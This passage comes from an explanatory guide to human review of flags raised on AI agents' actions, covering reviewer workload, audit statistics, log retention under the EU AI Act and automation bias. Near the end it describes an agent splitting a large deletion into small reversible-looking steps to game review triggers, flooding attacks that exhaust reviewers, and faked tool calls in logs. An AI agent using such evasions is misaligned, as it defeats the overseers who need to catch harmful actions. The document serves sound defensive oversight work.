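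The second reader is the language model proposed earlier to look for omitted context. The team can test it by removing a decisive entry from some practice packets and counting how often it detects the gap. If it detects only half of the gaps, reviewers should know that before they treat a packet as complete because the model reported nothing missing.

### The reading time for 200 flags

Suppose a team receives 200 flags a day. Reviewers spend five minutes on each, widen the window for 40 of them, and read four transcripts in full. The total is

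$$200 \times 5\text{ min} + 40 \times 30\text{ min} + 4 \times 3\text{ h} \approx 16.7 + 20 + 12 = 48.7\text{ hours}$$

That is a day's work for about eight people reading six hours each. Reading all 200 transcripts in full, at three hours each, would take 600 hours, or a day's work for 100 people.

The estimate of three hours per transcript assumes fairly short transcripts of about 57,000 tokens, read at the same speed as prose. A 300,000-token transcript would take nearly 16 hours. If all the transcripts were that long, the four full readings would take 63 hours and the day's total would be about 100 hours, compared with 3,150 hours to read all 200 in full.

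The wording of the triggers greatly affects the workload. If the triggers applied to 100 flags instead of 40, the original total would rise from 49 hours to 79. Cutting the first packet from five minutes to four would save only a little over three hours.

### Auditing the verdicts

The team audits a random sample of flags that reviewers decided on the first packet alone, to estimate how often that packet leads to the wrong verdict. A different reviewer reads each transcript in full, without knowing the earlier verdict, and the team calculates the share of verdicts that were reversed.

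If the true reversal rate is $r$, the chance of finding no reversals in $n$ audits is $(1-r)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound, the team finds the value of $r$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-r)^{150} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.02$$

With no reversals in 150 audits, the team can be 95% confident that the true reversal rate is below about 2%. For large samples with no reversals, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of audits. A single reversal in the 150 would raise the bound to about 3%. If two of the four daily full readings are random audits, the team needs 75 working days to reach 150.

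The miss rate can be high even when the reversal rate is low. If 8% of flags are real violations, as in the queue described earlier, a sample of 150 contains only about 12. Even if reviewers judged all 12 correctly, their true miss rate could be as high as 22%. The team should audit extra cases where a miss would do serious harm, and adjust the overall figures for the oversampling. An audit of flags also doesn't cover harmful actions that were never flagged, so the team needs a separate sample of unflagged actions.

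We should expect some reversals, because people change their minds even when the evidence stays the same. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months before. The examiners didn't know they had already seen the prints. They repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

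If reviewers of agents were equally inconsistent, about 15 of 150 verdicts would change even if no context were missing. The figure may be lower for routine flags, because the researchers had chosen difficult prints and examiners were more consistent on easier ones. But if an audit finds no reversals, the team should check whether the auditors knew the earlier verdicts.

To distinguish missing context from ordinary inconsistency, the auditor should name the entry that changed the verdict. If the first packet already contained that entry, the window didn't cause the change. If the entry was missing, the team can apply the put-back test by adding it to the packet and giving the packet to a new reviewer. The team could instead subtract the retest rate (how often reviewers change their minds on identical packets) from the reversal rate, but this is less reliable with small samples. With 150 cases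 in each group, a reversal rate of 14% and a retest rate of 10% could easily differ by chance.

A verdict based on the full record can also be wrong. The auditor may miss the decisive line after hours of reading, or the log may be incomplete or contain faked tool calls. In the security-testing study, professionals with the same full history disagreed on about one call in eight.

A second opinion should catch some of these mistakes. Examiners whom Ulery and colleagues retested on matching prints they had previously declared different repeated the mistake only 30% of the time, so another look had a good chance of exposing it. Serious findings should get two independent full readings. The second reading adds three hours per finding. If the two readers disagree, the team shouldn't treat the case as settled.

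### What to keep in the log

A reviewer can open a wider window only if the material still exists. The log needs to contain:

- every message from the user, with its time, and a note of any approval given elsewhere
- every tool call and its complete output, including the contents of any script that the agent ran
- every request that the harness sent to the model, which shows what compaction removed
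- the account and permissions that the agent used, and who assigned it the task
- the state of the target before and after any action that deletes or shares data
- the packet that the reviewer saw, the parts they opened, and each verdict they gave

All entries should use the same clock, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The last item is easy to overlook, but without it nobody can later tell whether the reviewer saw the decisive message.

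The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. High-risk systems include certain systems used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that tidies a company's code would probably not count as high-risk.

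The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data most systems must record. A company could log that an agent deleted 12 branches without keeping the listing that showed who owned them. Whether or not that log would satisfy the law, it would be too little for a reviewer to judge the deletion fairly.

Providers, the companies that supply a system, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months is long enough for the 75-day audit above, but not for a retest seven months later like the one with fingerprint examiners.

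Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that these people can interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. An overseer given a fixed excerpt, with no right to open the rest, would probably struggle to interpret the output correctly. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Having two reviewers independently read a serious finding would be a similar precaution.

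None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed high-risk uses in August 2026, but amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex also exempts most systems put on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

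Privacy law limits how much a company can keep. Under the amended Act, EU data protection law still applies to personal data and overrides both six-month minimums where it requires something different. Data protection law includes the principle of data minimisation, under which an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The possibility that someone may want to read them later is a weak justification for keeping every customer record an agent has opened.

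A company can reduce the conflict by keeping complete outputs for flagged runs and deleting personal details from the rest sooner, though a later alert may make an old, unflagged run important. It can also hide names, as in the ledger, as long as the reviewer can reveal them when the verdict depends on someone's identity. The company needs a way to suspend deletion, because the amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep data for compliance checks.

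### Cost, delay, gaming and false confidence

Few teams can employ eight people to read transcripts. The rest should first reduce false flags by improving their automated judge. If a miss would do very little harm, even five minutes may be too much, and by the loss formula, it would be better to leave the decision to software.

Delay matters more when the agent is still running. Reading all three windows takes at least three hours and 35 minutes, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The team can immediately suspend the agent's power to delete or share data and give the verdict later. Most flags are false, so suspending it after every flag would interrupt much legitimate work. It makes more sense to suspend it only when further harm would be irreversible.

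People and agents can also game the triggers. An agent might split one large deletion into small ones that each look reversible. A reviewer might avoid another half hour of reading by recording that the user's consent was clear. Random audits help because they don't depend on the triggers, but they are unlikely to catch a single act. With two audits among 200 flags, any one flag has a 1% chance of being selected. Somebody who cheated on 100 flags would have a 63% chance of being audited at least once.

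An attacker could instead set off so many triggers that the reviewers become exhausted. In Turan's simulation, sending fewer routine actions for review protected against this only until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the attack succeeded roughly 80% of the time. A team can limit how many flags one agent may generate before its work stops. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar limit. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. That suits an agent that is stuck, but during a deliberate flood it gives a person more to review, so pausing the agent would be safer.

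The hardest objection to answer is that a human check may make people feel safer without catching much. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A warning in a manual won't help much if the reviewer has 200 flags with a green tick beside each one.

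Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that a person may add little to an automated judge. The judge let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. The testers saw ordinary prompts rather than evidence packets, so reviewers using this procedure might do much better, but nobody has shown that they would. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

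The record of a review should state what the reviewer did. "Approved by a human" could describe a full reading or a single click. "One reviewer read the first packet for five minutes and found no violation" gives a later reader a much better idea of how far to trust the verdict.
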